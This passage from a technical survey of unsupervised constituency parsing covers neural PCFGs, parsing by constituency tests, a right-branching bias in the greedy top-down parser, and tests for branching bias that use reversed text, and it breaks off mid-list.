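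*p*(*t*) = ∏ π_r, for every rule *r* used in *t*

*p*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*t*), for every tree *t* whose words are *x*

With ordinary linguistic names for the symbols, the tree for "the dog chased a cat" takes ten rule applications: one to start, four to divide phrases and five to produce words. The rule "noun phrase → determiner noun" applies twice, to "the dog" and "a cat". Its probability therefore counts twice toward the probability of this sentence, and again wherever else a determiner precedes a noun. Training favors rules that the grammar can reuse in this way. The symbols themselves start out as numbers, and none is marked in advance as a noun phrase.

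The sum is enormous. The neural PCFG of Kim, Dyer and Rush has 30 phrase symbols and 60 word-class symbols. With every choice of symbols, the 14 binary trees of a five-word sentence become nearly nine quadrillion labelled trees. The inside algorithm avoids listing them by working from short spans to long ones. Write β(*i*, *j*, *A*) for the total probability that symbol *A* produces words *i* to *j*. Then:

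β(*i*, *j*, *A*) = Σ π(*A* → *B C*) · β(*i*, *k*, *B*) · β(*k* + 1, *j*, *C*)

where the sum runs over every pair of symbols *B* and *C* and every place *k* to divide the span. Each span needs only the stored totals of shorter spans. The computation is exact, and its cost grows with the cube of the sentence length.

Researchers had known this method for decades but found it hard to learn meaningful grammars with it. When Kim, Dyer and Rush gave every rule its own adjustable probability, the trees scored below 35. The score rose to 50.8 when a neural network computed the probabilities from vectors for the symbols, so that what was learned about one symbol also applied to similar ones. Their compound PCFG adds a vector for each sentence, which adjusts all the rule probabilities for that sentence. If the verb is "watched", the object is more likely to be a film, but an ordinary PCFG can't pass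 that information between branches. The compound version scored 55.2 on English and 36.0 on Chinese, where right-branching trees score 20.0. They chose some settings, including the number of symbols, by their scores on validation trees.

These grammars are poor language models. The compound PCFG's perplexity was 196, against 86 for an ordinary LSTM. Kim, Dyer and Rush nearly closed a similar gap by letting each word depend on all the previous words as well as on the tree, but the parsing score then fell to about 25. The grammar seems to find good trees partly because it has no other way to use context when predicting words.

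Higher sentence probability doesn't guarantee better trees. Kim, Dyer and Rush cite earlier work that trained a simple PCFG on gold trees and then continued training on words alone. The further training raised the probability of the text but moved the grammar well away from the one learned from the gold trees.

### Altered sentences

Cao and colleagues turned the linguists' constituency tests into a parser. For each span of words in a sentence, a program makes eight altered versions of the sentence. For example, testing "the london market" in "by midday, the london market was in full retreat" produces "by midday, it was in full retreat" and "it was the london market that by midday, was in full retreat". The other alterations replace the span with "ones" or "did so", move it to the front or the end, or join it to a copy of itself with "and". A 30-word sentence needs about 3,000 altered versions.

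The team trained RoBERTa to judge these sentences by having it tell real sentences from damaged ones, using five million news sentences. A program made the damaged sentences by shuffling, swapping, dropping or moving words, or by generating a whole sentence from word-pair statistics. A span's score is the network's average judgement over the span's eight alterations, and the parser picks the binary tree with the highest total. The parser scored 48.2.

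The team then refined the network on its own output. They parsed a batch of sentences, treated the resulting trees as correct, and adjusted the network to accept alterations of the spans in those trees and reject alterations of other spans. Repeating this raised the average score to 62.8, the best published result at the time. The refinement used the test sentences without their trees, but leaving them out gave the same average.

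One of the paper's comparisons complicates the idea that the parser works by judging grammaticality. Before refinement, Cao and colleagues compared their grammaticality model with a version of RoBERTa trained on linguists' examples of good and bad sentences. That version agreed far better with linguists (a correlation of 0.73 against 0.21) but parsed about 6 points worse. They suggest this is because failed constituency tests look more like randomly damaged sentences than like textbook examples.

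Refinement also changed which sentences the network accepted as grammatical. "Did so" can replace a verb phrase but not a prepositional phrase, yet the share of prepositional phrases for which the network accepted this substitution rose from 17% to 73% after refinement. The refined network is therefore a good detector of constituents, but its outputs are no longer judgements of grammaticality in the linguists' sense. The researchers also supplied the tests, which they acknowledge is knowledge the parser didn't have to learn.

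### Paraphrases and combined parsers

Substitution and movement both assume that constituents stay together when a sentence changes. Paraphrasing relies on the same assumption. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each sentence in several ways, and counted the word strings that reappeared. They counted only the longest shared strings, because otherwise every fragment of a shared phrase would count too.

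Take "the dog chased a cat" and two paraphrases, "a cat was chased by the dog" and "it was a cat that the dog chased". The string "a cat" survives twice. "The dog" survives once on its own, and once inside "the dog chased", which is not a constituent. The counts are noisy, then, but they point in the right direction. The method multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for strings that few other sentences share:

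score(*s*) = *F*(*s*) · log(*N* / *N_s*)

where *F*(*s*) measures how often string *s* survives, *N* is the number of sentences in the corpus and *N_s* the number in which *s* survives. A tree's score, which the paper calls its semantic information, is the sum over its spans. Chen and colleagues trained PCFGs to prefer trees with high scores, while still rewarding sentence probability.

This raised English scores by 13 points on average across five kinds of PCFG, and the best reached 66.9 on the test set. Without a grammar, picking the tree with the highest total gave 58.3, so the grammar evidently filtered out some of the noise. GPT-4o-mini scored 36.2 when asked directly for a bracketing. That is little evidence of what current models could do, but it shows that the parser wasn't copying brackets the model could already produce.

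Chen and colleagues also trained eight copies of each PCFG on sentence probability alone, the standard word-prediction objective, and compared their trees for the same sentences. The copies that gave a sentence a higher probability didn't parse it noticeably better. The correlation between probability and parsing accuracy was between −0.01 and 0.11, depending on the kind of grammar, while the correlation between semantic information and parsing accuracy was between 0.63 and 0.93.

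Another way to improve on a single parser is to combine several. Shayegh, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, took seven parsers, including ON-LSTM, DIORA, both neural grammars and the constituency-test parser, and for each sentence chose the tree whose spans appear most often in their outputs. The combined trees scored 70.4, while the best single parser averaged 62.9. The score rose to 72.8 when they combined the best run of each parser, which can only be identified using gold trees, and trained another network on the resulting trees.

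Combining the parsers helps because they make different mistakes. Three parsers that each scored about 60 against the gold trees scored only 56 to 64 against each other, while three runs of DIORA scored 74 to 75 against each other, so the trees depend partly on the method. Since combining the parsers brings the result closer to the gold trees, the structure they share is more likely to come from English than from any one method, although averaging would not remove a bias common to all seven.

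### Scores up to 2024 and the current best

Unless otherwise noted in the table, scores are sentence-level F1 on section 23, without punctuation, averaged over several runs. Under these rules, right-branching trees score 39.5 and the best possible binary trees score about 84. The results from before 2025 are no longer current.

| Method | Year | English F1 | Setting | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
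| **Before 2025** | | | | |
| PRPN, language-modelling version | 2017 | 37.4 | Rerun in 2018; right-branching trees score 16.5 in the same table | Htut and colleagues |
| PRPN, retuned | 2019 | 47.3 | Tuned on validation trees | Kim, Dyer and Rush |
| ON-LSTM | 2018 | 47.7 | Original settings | Kim, Dyer and Rush |
| URNNG | 2019 | 40.7 | Text keeps punctuation; right-branching trees score 34.8 | Kim, Rush and colleagues |
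| DIORA | 2019 | 58.9 | Best run; trained with punctuation | Kim, Dyer and Rush |
| Neural PCFG | 2019 | 50.8 | Some settings chosen on validation trees | Kim, Dyer and Rush |
| Compound PCFG | 2019 | 55.2 | Some settings chosen on validation trees | Kim, Dyer and Rush |
| XLNet distances | 2020 | 40.1 | Layer and measure chosen on validation trees | *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* |
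| XLNet distances with right-branching term | 2020 | 48.3 | As above | *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* |
| Constituency tests | 2020 | 62.8 | After refinement | Cao and colleagues |
| Seven parsers combined | 2023 | 70.4 | No selection of best runs | Shayegh and colleagues |
| PCFG with semantic information | 2024 | 66.9 | Uses paraphrases from GPT-4o-mini | Chen and colleagues |
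| **2025 and 2026** | | | | |
| Compact PCFG, 30 phrase symbols | 2025 | 46.2 | Words only | *Probability Distribution Collapse* |
| Compact PCFG, 90 phrase symbols | 2025 | 70.2 | Uses trees from earlier unsupervised parsers | *Probability Distribution Collapse* |
| Holographic PCFG | 2026 | 64.6 | Words only | Yamaki and colleagues |
| Holographic PCFG with semantic information | 2026 | 68.1 | Uses paraphrases from GPT-4o-mini | Yamaki and colleagues |

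The XLNet rows are the most directly relevant to ordinary language models, since nobody built trees into XLNet or trained it to parse, and its scores are among the lowest. The higher scores mostly come from systems whose designers assumed that sentences have trees and left the system to learn which ones.

Recent work has concentrated on PCFGs. After 2019, researchers improved them by increasing the number of symbols from 30 to several thousand. *Probability Distribution Collapse* argues that much of this capacity was wasted because many symbols had nearly the same rule probabilities. The paper changes how the network computes the probabilities so that the symbols stay distinct. With 90 phrase symbols, the new grammar scored 70.2, slightly above the 69.6 of a grammar with 4,500.

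During training, however, the researchers steered both grammars towards trees from three earlier unsupervised parsers. Without those trees, the new design scored 46.2 with 30 symbols, below the 52.3 that the paper lists for the original neural PCFG. With gold trees instead, it scored 73.7. The redesign therefore makes a grammar better at learning from trees supplied to it, and the score of 70.2 is weak evidence about what a grammar can learn from words alone.

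Yamaki and colleagues achieved the best words-only parsing score of these two years, 64.6 over five runs. Their holographic PCFG represents each symbol as a vector and uses circular correlation, a fixed mathematical operation, to score how well one symbol fits as the child of another. The order of the two symbols matters, so a noun phrase inside a clause gets a different score from a clause inside a noun phrase. The grammar needs only one additional learned vector each for left children, right children and words, which cuts the parameters for scoring rules by 99.94% compared with the preceding design. With operations that ignore order, the parsing score fell to between 51 and 52.

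The same grammar scored 59.5 on Japanese, 30 points above left-branching trees, so its success is not limited to right-branching languages. It scored almost as well, 58.9, on Japanese characters with no word boundaries marked. But Yamaki and colleagues also found that their grammar and the preceding design could fit unseen text equally well while assigning it different trees. They attribute the difference in parsing scores to the path training happened to take.

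## Right-branching bias in the greedy top-down parser

PRPN and ON-LSTM turn their scores into trees with the same greedy top-down parser, which Shen and colleagues introduced along with PRPN. In the PRPN example above, each number belonged to a gap between two words. The parser in both papers instead attaches each number to the word after the gap. Dyer and colleagues showed that, because of this small difference, the parser can never produce some trees and tends to return right-branching ones.

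### The four rules

The parser takes one score per word. Here [*i*, *j*] is the span from word *i* to word *j*, and *k* is the position of its highest score. The parser starts with the whole sentence and applies whichever rule fits until only single words remain.

| Rule | When it applies | Resulting parts |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT | Three or more words, highest score on the first | [*i*, *i*] and [*i* + 1, *j*] |
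| RIGHT | Three or more words, highest score on the last | [*i*, *j* − 1] and [*j*, *j*] |
| MIDDLE | Highest score on a word in between | [*i*, *k* − 1] and [*k*, *j*] |
| BINARY | Two words | one word each |

Suppose a model gives "the dog chased a cat" the invented scores the 2, dog 1, chased 4, a 3, cat 1. The parser then works as follows:

1. "Chased" has the highest score and is in the middle of the sentence, so MIDDLE gives "the dog" and "chased a cat".
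2. BINARY splits "the dog".
3. In "chased a cat", "chased" still has the highest score and is now the first word, so LEFT separates it from "a cat".
4. BINARY splits "a cat".

The result matches the linguists' tree, but the score of "a" played no part in step 3. MIDDLE always puts the highest-scoring word at the front of the right-hand part, so the next cut in that part comes straight after that word. *test_phrase_grammar.py*, a script that scores a language model's trees against a treebank, makes both cuts in one step. It splits the words into those before the highest-scoring word, the word itself and those after it, then joins the last two pieces.

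The first word's score can also change the tree, although no gap comes before that word. Shen and colleagues measured its distance from the end of the previous sentence or from a filler symbol. If "the" scored 5 instead of 2, LEFT would cut it off first, MIDDLE would then separate "dog" from "chased a cat", and the parser would return the fully right-branching tree.

Dyer and colleagues also describe a mirrored parser, in which MIDDLE gives [*i*, *k*] and [*k* + 1, *j*], so the highest-scoring word ends the left part. With the original scores, this version splits the sentence after "chased" and returns (((the dog) chased) (a cat)). It finds both noun phrases but groups the verb with its subject instead of its object.

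### Trees the parser cannot produce

Dyer and colleagues give the example "some trees grow branches leftwards", with the structure ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). "Grow branches" is a unit under the substitution test because "do so" can replace it.

To build this tree, the parser must first cut between "trees" and "grow". LEFT can only cut after the first word of the sentence and RIGHT only before the last, so MIDDLE must make the cut, which it does only if "grow" has the highest score. But "grow" then also has the highest score in "grow branches leftwards", so LEFT separates it from "branches leftwards". The parser returns ((some trees) (grow (branches leftwards))) whatever the other scores are.

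A parser that scores gaps does not have this problem. Take these distances:

some (1) trees (4) grow (1) branches (2) leftwards

The parser first cuts at the 4. That gap now lies between the two parts, so it doesn't affect later cuts. The largest remaining distance in "grow branches leftwards" is the 2, and cutting there gives the correct tree.

In general, the parser fails when a group of two or more words is immediately followed by a group that itself begins with a group of two or more words. If single words have no brackets, such a tree contains the string ")((". Dyer and colleagues proved that the parser can produce every binary tree without that string and no others. They named it the COO parser, for "close-open-open", with a bar over the letters to show that the pattern is forbidden.

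### Counting the reachable trees

Let *a*ₙ be the number of different trees the parser can produce for *n* words. For one or two words there is only one tree, so *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1. For longer sentences:

*a*ₙ = 2*a*ₙ₋₁ + Σ *a*ₖ₋₁ · *a*ₙ₋ₖ, with *k* running from 3 to *n* − 1

The term 2*a*ₙ₋₁ covers LEFT and RIGHT, each of which removes one word and leaves *n* − 1 to parse. The sum covers MIDDLE. When word *k* has the highest score, the *k* − 1 words before it can form any reachable tree, word *k* stands alone, and the *n* − *k* words after it can form any reachable tree. The sum leaves out *k* = 2 because a cut before the second word is also a cut after the first, which LEFT already covers. (The formula in the paper starts at *k* = 2 and so counts those trees twice, which would give three trees for a three-word sentence that has only two.)

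The resulting numbers match OEIS's *A082582*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

| Words | All binary trees | Reachable trees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| 6 | 42 | 35 | 83% |
| 10 | 4,862 | 2,327 | 48% |
| 20 | 1,767,263,190 | 172,431,935 | 10% |

For long sentences, each extra word multiplies the number of trees the parser can reach by about 3.4 and the number of all binary trees by about 4, so the reachable share shrinks towards zero.

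The effect on F1 is much smaller, because F1 counts spans and the parser can usually reach a tree that shares most of its spans with the unreachable one. For "some trees grow branches leftwards", the parser can still get two of the three spans right. If the treebank left "grow branches leftwards" flat, as it does many phrases, the reachable and unreachable trees would score the same. Dyer and colleagues likewise assumed that, on English, the missing trees lower the parser's score by less than its preference for right-branching trees raises it.

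### Why the parser favours right-branching trees

The bias appears even in a three-word sentence with random scores, where each word is equally likely to have the highest score. If the first word scores highest, LEFT cuts after the first word, and if the second does, MIDDLE cuts in the same place. Either way, the result is the right-branching tree. Only a highest score on the third word gives the left-branching tree, so the right-branching tree appears two times in three instead of half the time. With random scores, the cut after the first word is twice as likely as any other cut in every span of three or more words.

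Dyer and colleagues calculated that, in longer sentences, random scores make a group of a given length twice as likely to be a constituent at the end of the sentence as at the beginning. A group of *ℓ* words at the end appears in the tree if either its first word or the word before it has the highest score among those *ℓ* + 1 words, which has probability 2/(*ℓ* + 1). A group of *ℓ* words at the start appears only if the word after it scores higher than all of them, which has probability 1/(*ℓ* + 1). In "the dog chased a cat", random scores produce "chased a cat" half the time and "the dog chased" a quarter of the time. If all 14 trees were equally likely, each group would appear 29% of the time.

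To see how much this raises scores on English, Dyer and colleagues simulated the parser with random scores. Its expected F1 on the test set was 19.9, against 18.3 for trees drawn uniformly from all binary trees and 16.8 for the mirrored parser. On the short sentences of WSJ10, the figures were 37.5, 33.7 and 31.6. In their work on branching bias in pretrained models, Li and colleagues ran the same parser with random scores on English and on English with the word order reversed, and found a difference of 3.2 points. This is almost the same as the 3.1-point difference between Dyer and colleagues' original and mirrored parsers on the test set.

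The parser's bias alone adds less than two points on full-length sentences and almost four on short ones. The original PRPN paper reported parsing scores only on WSJ10, where the bias matters more.

### An ordinary LSTM does as well as ON-LSTM

*Ordered Neurons* credited its parsing results to gates that make the network erase its memory in a fixed order. Dyer and colleagues tested whether these gates were necessary. They trained an ordinary two-layer LSTM with about the same number of parameters on the same Penn Treebank text, and selected the model that best predicted the validation text. They scored each word by adding up the LSTM's forget-gate values at that word, as a measure of how much it was erasing, and then ran both versions of the parser.

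| Source of scores | WSJ10 | Test set | WSJ10, mirrored parser | Test set, mirrored parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, layer 1 | 58.4 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| LSTM, layer 2 | 58.4 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 35.1 |
| LSTM, both layers | 60.1 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 33.8 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 65.1 | 47.7 | not reported | not reported |

On the test set, the ordinary LSTM scored within a point of ON-LSTM. ON-LSTM's result depended on choosing its second layer, since its first and third scored only 20.0 and 36.6, whereas the LSTM scored 47.0 with both its layers added together. The LSTM also predicted words slightly better, with a perplexity of 54.6 against 56.2. ON-LSTM kept a clear lead only on short sentences.

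The comparison weakens the case that ON-LSTM's ordered memory is what finds the constituents, but it leaves open whether the ordinary LSTM has learned them. The ordinary LSTM's 47.0 is 27 points above the parser's expected score with random numbers, so the parser's bias alone cannot explain the result. The forget gates carry information that helps build English trees. But right-branching trees score 39.8 under the same rules, and the parser would produce them from any values that fell steadily from the first word to the last, even if those values held no information about the particular sentence.

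PRPN gives better evidence that the match is not just a preference for right-branching trees. Htut and colleagues tested it on the genre-mixed sentences of the inference corpus. The trees from its language-modelling version were no closer to strictly right-branching trees than random trees were (26.9, versus 28.0 for random trees), but they agreed much more with the output of a parser trained on gold trees (45.7, versus 27.0 for random trees). The version tuned for parsing did lean right, scoring 37 to 41 against right-branching trees, and it agreed with the trained parser about equally well.

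### What the mirrored parser's 13-point loss measures

Switching to the mirrored parser cut the LSTM's score from 47.0 to 33.8, even with the same LSTM and gate values. This 13-point loss is over four times the difference between the two parsers on random scores, and it leaves the LSTM six points below right-branching trees. The random-score simulation therefore understates how much the choice of parser matters when the scores carry information.

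Verbs probably explain part of this. Zhang (2020), in *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, trained ON-LSTM five times, with an average F1 of 46.4, and found that the network tended to put its highest score right before a verb. In 30 randomly chosen subordinate clauses, the highest cut fell directly before the main or auxiliary verb 67% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The gold trees never had their highest cut there. ON-LSTM split "before prices stabilize" in front of "stabilize", so "prices stabilize" was not a unit.

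The same behavior helps with verb phrases. When a verb has the highest score in a span, the parser groups it with everything that follows and then splits the verb from those words, which gives the usual shape of an English verb phrase. ON-LSTM found 55.5% of verb phrases in Zhang's runs, against 12.5% for random trees, but only 20.8% of subordinate clauses. The mirrored parser would end a phrase at the verb, grouping it with its subject. A network that had learned little more than to erase a lot at verbs could therefore do fairly well with the original parser and badly with the mirrored one.

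Dyer and colleagues attribute the right-hand version's advantage to a bias that happens to match English. Choosing that version because it scores higher on English adds knowledge of the language that did not come from the network.

Cutting before the highest-scoring word also has a justification that applies to any language, though: if a network erases a lot at the first word of a new phrase, the cut should come before that word. The mirrored parser cuts one word later, so some of the 13 points may come from cutting in the wrong place rather than from a mismatch with English branching. This argument supports only the position of the first cut. It does not justify automatically separating the highest-scoring word from everything after it.

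Li, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods*, found a similar loss with PRPN, which they tuned by word prediction without gold trees. Reversing the parser's preference lowered PRPN's English score by more than 10 points. On Japanese, PRPN with the usual parser averaged 17.3, compared with 20.6 for left-branching trees and 6.4 for right-branching ones, and the paper attributes the poor result to the parser's bias. That is plausible, but PRPN's Japanese scores varied widely between runs, and the paper does not report the reversed parser's score on Japanese. If the bias is the cause, the reversed parser should score higher there.

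### Possible fixes

Dyer and colleagues propose removing the bias by scoring either the gaps between words, so that each cut uses up its own score, or every span, as Cao and colleagues' constituency-test parser does. Both methods allow every binary tree. Dyer and colleagues considered it difficult to find numbers inside an ordinary network that correspond to gaps or spans, because a forget gate gives one value per word.

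The difficulty hardly arises for PRPN, whose distances described gaps from the start. The transformer distances in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* are also gap scores. The code needs only a small change. The short code note *distance to tree with different branching biases* (hantek, 2021) gives right-biased, left-biased and balanced versions. The balanced version ignores the score of the first word in each span and cuts before the highest-scoring of the others.

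Li and colleagues computed the same kind of distances from an LSTM's hidden states and used a gap-scoring parser. The LSTM scored 28.7 and random scores gave 18.3, so the LSTM still beat chance by about 10 points without a biased parser. The difference between 28.7 and Dyer and colleagues' 47.0 cannot be attributed to the parser alone, because the two experiments also used different internal values, training text and averaging. Dyer and colleagues could have isolated the parser's effect by running their forget-gate scores through a gap-scoring parser, but they did not.

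Even with gap scores and an unbiased parser, the order in which a network reads a sentence limits the trees it can find. Li and Risteski (2021), in *The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing*, proved that gap distances can represent the most probable parse of any sentence from a probabilistic context-free grammar if each distance can depend on the whole sentence. The distances in PRPN and ON-LSTM cannot depend on the whole sentence because these networks read from left to right. In Li and Risteski's example, "I drink coffee with milk" and "I drink coffee with friends", "with milk" modifies "coffee" and "with friends" modifies "drink". A left-to-right network has to fix the earlier distances before it reaches the last word, so they are the same in both sentences. In the grammars they built for the proof, only the last word shows which of many trees is correct, so a left-to-right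 parser can do no better than guess.

*Self-Training for Unsupervised Parsing with PRPN* (2020) kept the original procedure, calling the concerns about bias serious but largely separate from the question of whether training PRPN on its own trees helps. That is reasonable for a comparison that uses the same parser throughout, but such a comparison would not support a claim that PRPN had discovered English syntax.

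### A learned branching direction

A preference for one branching direction need not be a flaw. Noam Chomsky proposed that children learning a language set a "head-directionality parameter", which determines whether heads come first or last. Dyer and colleagues would accept a bias that the learner acquires for itself, citing evidence that children's earliest utterances already follow their language's word order and that infants are sensitive to its word-order patterns before they know any words. They also accept language-specific biases when the aim is only a better English parser, but object to ranking such parsers against models meant to explain how any language could be learned.

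*Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* offers some evidence that a system can learn branching direction. The parser learned from recorded speech cut into half-second pieces, and nothing in its design favoured either direction. On English it settled on right-branching trees and scored 57.10, while mechanical right-branching trees scored 57.11. On Korean, three of five runs began to produce some left-branching structures. The average Korean score was 18.5, roughly midway between the scores of mechanical right-branching and left-branching trees. The system seems to have learned the direction of English and little else, and the direction of Korean only some of the time.

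The greedy parser has no comparable step. Researchers choose between the two versions themselves, since neither is selected by training PRPN or the LSTM, and their choice stays the same whatever the language of the text.

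## Reversed and symmetric text as tests of branching bias

Dyer and colleagues' analysis applies only to the greedy top-down parser. Researchers also extract trees with other algorithms and from other internal values, and any of these could favour one branching direction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) devised a test for branching bias that works for any system. They scored the system on a language and on the same language with every sentence reversed, then compared the results. Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *Tree-shape Uncertainty for Analyzing the Inherent Branching Bias of Unsupervised Parsing Models*, objected that this test assumes too much about what can be inferred from a text, and built one that needs no gold trees.

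### The branching gap

Reversing "the dog chased a cat" gives "cat a chased dog the", and reversing its tree gives (((cat a) chased) (dog the)). The verb now joins its object on the left, so a mostly right-branching language has become a mostly left-branching one. Li and colleagues define the branching gap as:

gap = F1 on the original language − F1 on the reversed language

The scores use each language's own gold trees. Fully right-branching trees score 67 on the example sentence and 33 on its reversal, a gap of 33. A system with no branching preference should have a gap close to zero.

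Li and colleagues trained BERT, GPT-2 and an LSTM on a million lines of Wikipedia plus the Penn Treebank's training text, then trained new copies on the same text reversed. GPT-2 and the LSTM predict each word from the words before it, while BERT fills in blanked-out words using the words on both sides.

A gap could come from the parsing algorithm, from the internal values it receives, or from the language model. To test an algorithm alone, the team gave it random scores. To test a type of internal value, they computed distances from random hidden vectors or attention weights and used an algorithm that had shown no bias. To test a language model, they used the model's real hidden vectors with the same algorithm.

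The algorithms include DIST, the gap-distance parser from *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* with its right-branching term removed, and MART, a top-down parser that works from a table of scores between pairs of words. ATTNSPAN scores spans by their attention weights. All parsing results are corpus-level F1 scores.

| Part under test | English | Reversed English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
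| **Algorithm, with random scores** | | | |
| DIST | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 |
| ATTNSPAN | 21.37 | 21.45 | −0.08 |
| MART | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
| **Internal values, random, with DIST** | | | |
| Hidden vectors | 18.39 | 18.29 | +0.10 |
| Attention to the whole sentence | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 |
| Attention to earlier words only | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 |
| **Trained model, with hidden vectors and DIST** | | | |
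| BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| GPT-2 | 23.85 | 26.09 | −2.24 |
| LSTM | 28.72 | 26.22 | +2.50 |
| **Fully right-branching trees** | 35.82 | 10.40 | +25.42 |

With no information about the sentences, MART scores almost 8 points higher than random trees on English. Its gap is more than three times the greedy parser's.

### Why attention to earlier words produces right-branching trees

The bias in GPT-2's type of attention, which Li and colleagues call prefix attention, has a mechanical cause. Each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, and its attention weights must add up to 1. The first word therefore puts all its weight on itself. If every word spreads its weight evenly, the second word has two weights of 1/2, the third has three of 1/3, and so on.

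DIST measures how much the weights change from one word to the next. The absolute differences between the weights for word *i* and word *i* + 1 sum to 2/(*i* + 1). For "the dog chased a cat", the four distances are 1.00, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40. Because the distances fall from left to right, cutting at the largest one each time produces the fully right-branching tree. Random weights add noise to this pattern, which is why the measured gap is 7 and not 25.

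Trained GPT-2 can depart from this pattern. When Li and colleagues let the DIST pipeline choose among hidden vectors and attention weights, GPT-2 scored 31.1 on English and 36.3 on reversed English. This gap of −5.2 is in the opposite direction to the bias in its attention.

### What a large or small gap shows

BERT with MART scored 35.82 on English, the same as right-branching trees to two decimal places, so the pipeline probably returned only right-branching trees. Li and colleagues chose its settings using validation trees, which would favor settings that produce right-branching trees. On reversed English, BERT with MART scored 19.5, about one point above random trees. The English score is therefore not evidence that BERT encodes constituents.

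BERT with DIST has almost no gap, so a fixed branching preference cannot explain its score. But its score of 24.9 is only about 7 points above random trees and 11 below right-branching ones. With the bias removed, there is only weak evidence that this small BERT learned syntax, at least in a form that DIST can detect.

A gap near zero does not rule out a bias towards balanced trees, because reversal cannot expose one. With random scores, ATTNSPAN beats random trees by 3 points in both directions, and Li and colleagues suspect that it favours balanced trees. A system could also have a gap of zero if it learned little more than which way its training language branches. It would return right-branching trees on English and left-branching trees on reversed English, scoring about 36 on each, so the comparison with right-branching trees is still necessary.

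The gaps for GPT-2 and the LSTM are too small to interpret confidently. Copies of GPT-2 that Li and colleagues trained on ordinary English from different random starting values differed by up to about 1.5 points. Both models read from left to right, yet their gaps have opposite signs.

### Whether models learn reversed text equally well

The test also assumes that a language model can learn reversed English as easily as English. If it can't, part of the gap comes from the model's learning rather than the extraction method. Reversal keeps constituents intact but can put a reflexive before the name it refers to, as when "John saw himself" becomes "himself saw John". *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), which includes fully reversed English among its artificial languages, notes that reversal badly disrupts links of this kind.

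Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and on altered versions of each, including full reversals. In most cases it learned the altered version as easily as the original, as measured by how well it predicted unseen text. This supports using reversed text to test for branching bias, although in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), GPT-2 learned reversed Italian more easily than Italian.

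Full reversal also has an advantage over smaller changes because it keeps a language consistent. Every phrase that put its head first now puts it last. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) reports on models trained on English or Japanese with one word-order pattern changed. These models learned the new pattern, but in all ten comparisons they picked the correct order less reliably than models trained on the real language.

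Transformers may also have their own word-order bias. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, generated 192 artificial languages from one grammar, with the same underlying trees and only the word order changed. Small GPT-2-style models predicted the left-branching versions better. For example, placing relative clauses before the noun lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 points.

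This is the same direction as GPT-2's negative gap on English, but Arzt and colleagues did not extract trees, and their result did not carry over to real languages. Across 68 of them, models trained on 5 megabytes of text showed no preference. Models trained on a gigabyte did best on subject-verb-object languages, which mostly branch right, and needed about 10% more bits per character for subject-object-verb languages. Arzt and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, since the best-resourced languages are mostly subject-verb-object. A preference in the architecture therefore seems unlikely to explain why trees from ordinary transformers match English.

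### A text does not fix its own branching direction

Ishii and Miyao's objection concerns the gold trees. Lifeng Jin and colleagues had tested a parser in 2018 on an artificial language whose sentences are an *a* followed by one or more *b*'s. They treated it as left-branching, since a left-branching grammar generates it. But a right-branching grammar generates the same sentences:

| Grammar | Rules and probabilities | Tree for "a b b b" |
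|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | S → S b (1/2); S → a b (1/2) | (((a b) b) b) |
| Right-branching | S → a B (1); B → b B (1/2); B → b (1/2) | (a (b (b b))) |

Both grammars give "a b b b" a probability of 1/8, and they agree on every other sentence too, so no one could tell from any amount of text which grammar produced it. If a parser returned right-branching trees, researchers who assumed the left-branching grammar would record a bias, even though those trees fit the text.

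The same problem affects the branching gap, because its size depends on the treebank as well as the system. In Li and colleagues' tables, fully right-branching trees have a gap of +25.4 on English, +11.7 on Chinese and −8.6 on German. On Korean the test could fail altogether. Right-branching trees on reversed text score the same as left-branching trees on the original, and in Yamaki and colleagues' list, left- and right-branching trees score almost the same on Korean. A parser that always branched right would therefore have a gap of less than one point there, despite being as biased as possible.

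Park and Kim (2024), in *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, proved a related result for probabilistic grammars. If a grammar has only one word class, *T*, and two mirror-image rules, *A* → *B T* and *A* → *T B*, the probability of a sentence depends only on the sum of the two rules' probabilities. A grammar that gives the rules probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 therefore fits any text exactly as well as one that gives them 0.3 and 0.7, but the two grammars can prefer trees that branch in opposite directions.

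The proof does not cover grammars with many word classes, but Park and Kim also ran an experiment on English. They steered grammars towards fully left-branching or fully right-branching trees during training and measured how well each fitted the text. The two kinds fitted almost equally well, with losses of 116.5 for left-branching and 116.1 for right-branching, where lower is better. Runs of the same kind varied by more than that difference. The parsing scores were 8.9 and 39.7. Steering towards more realistic trees, taken from earlier unsupervised parsers, gave somewhat lower losses of 111.5 to 113.4.

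### Training on text and its mirror image

Ishii and Miyao call a corpus "tree-shape uncertain" if, for every grammar that could have produced it, there is an equally complex grammar that gives the corpus the same probability but assigns trees that lean, on average, equally far the other way. Equal complexity matters because a large enough grammar can produce any finite corpus. In the *a*, *b* example, the right-branching grammar needs one more symbol and one more rule, so a learner that strongly favoured small grammars might choose the left-branching one.

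They then showed how to build such a corpus from any text:

1. Shuffle the vocabulary and pair off the words, so that each word has a partner.
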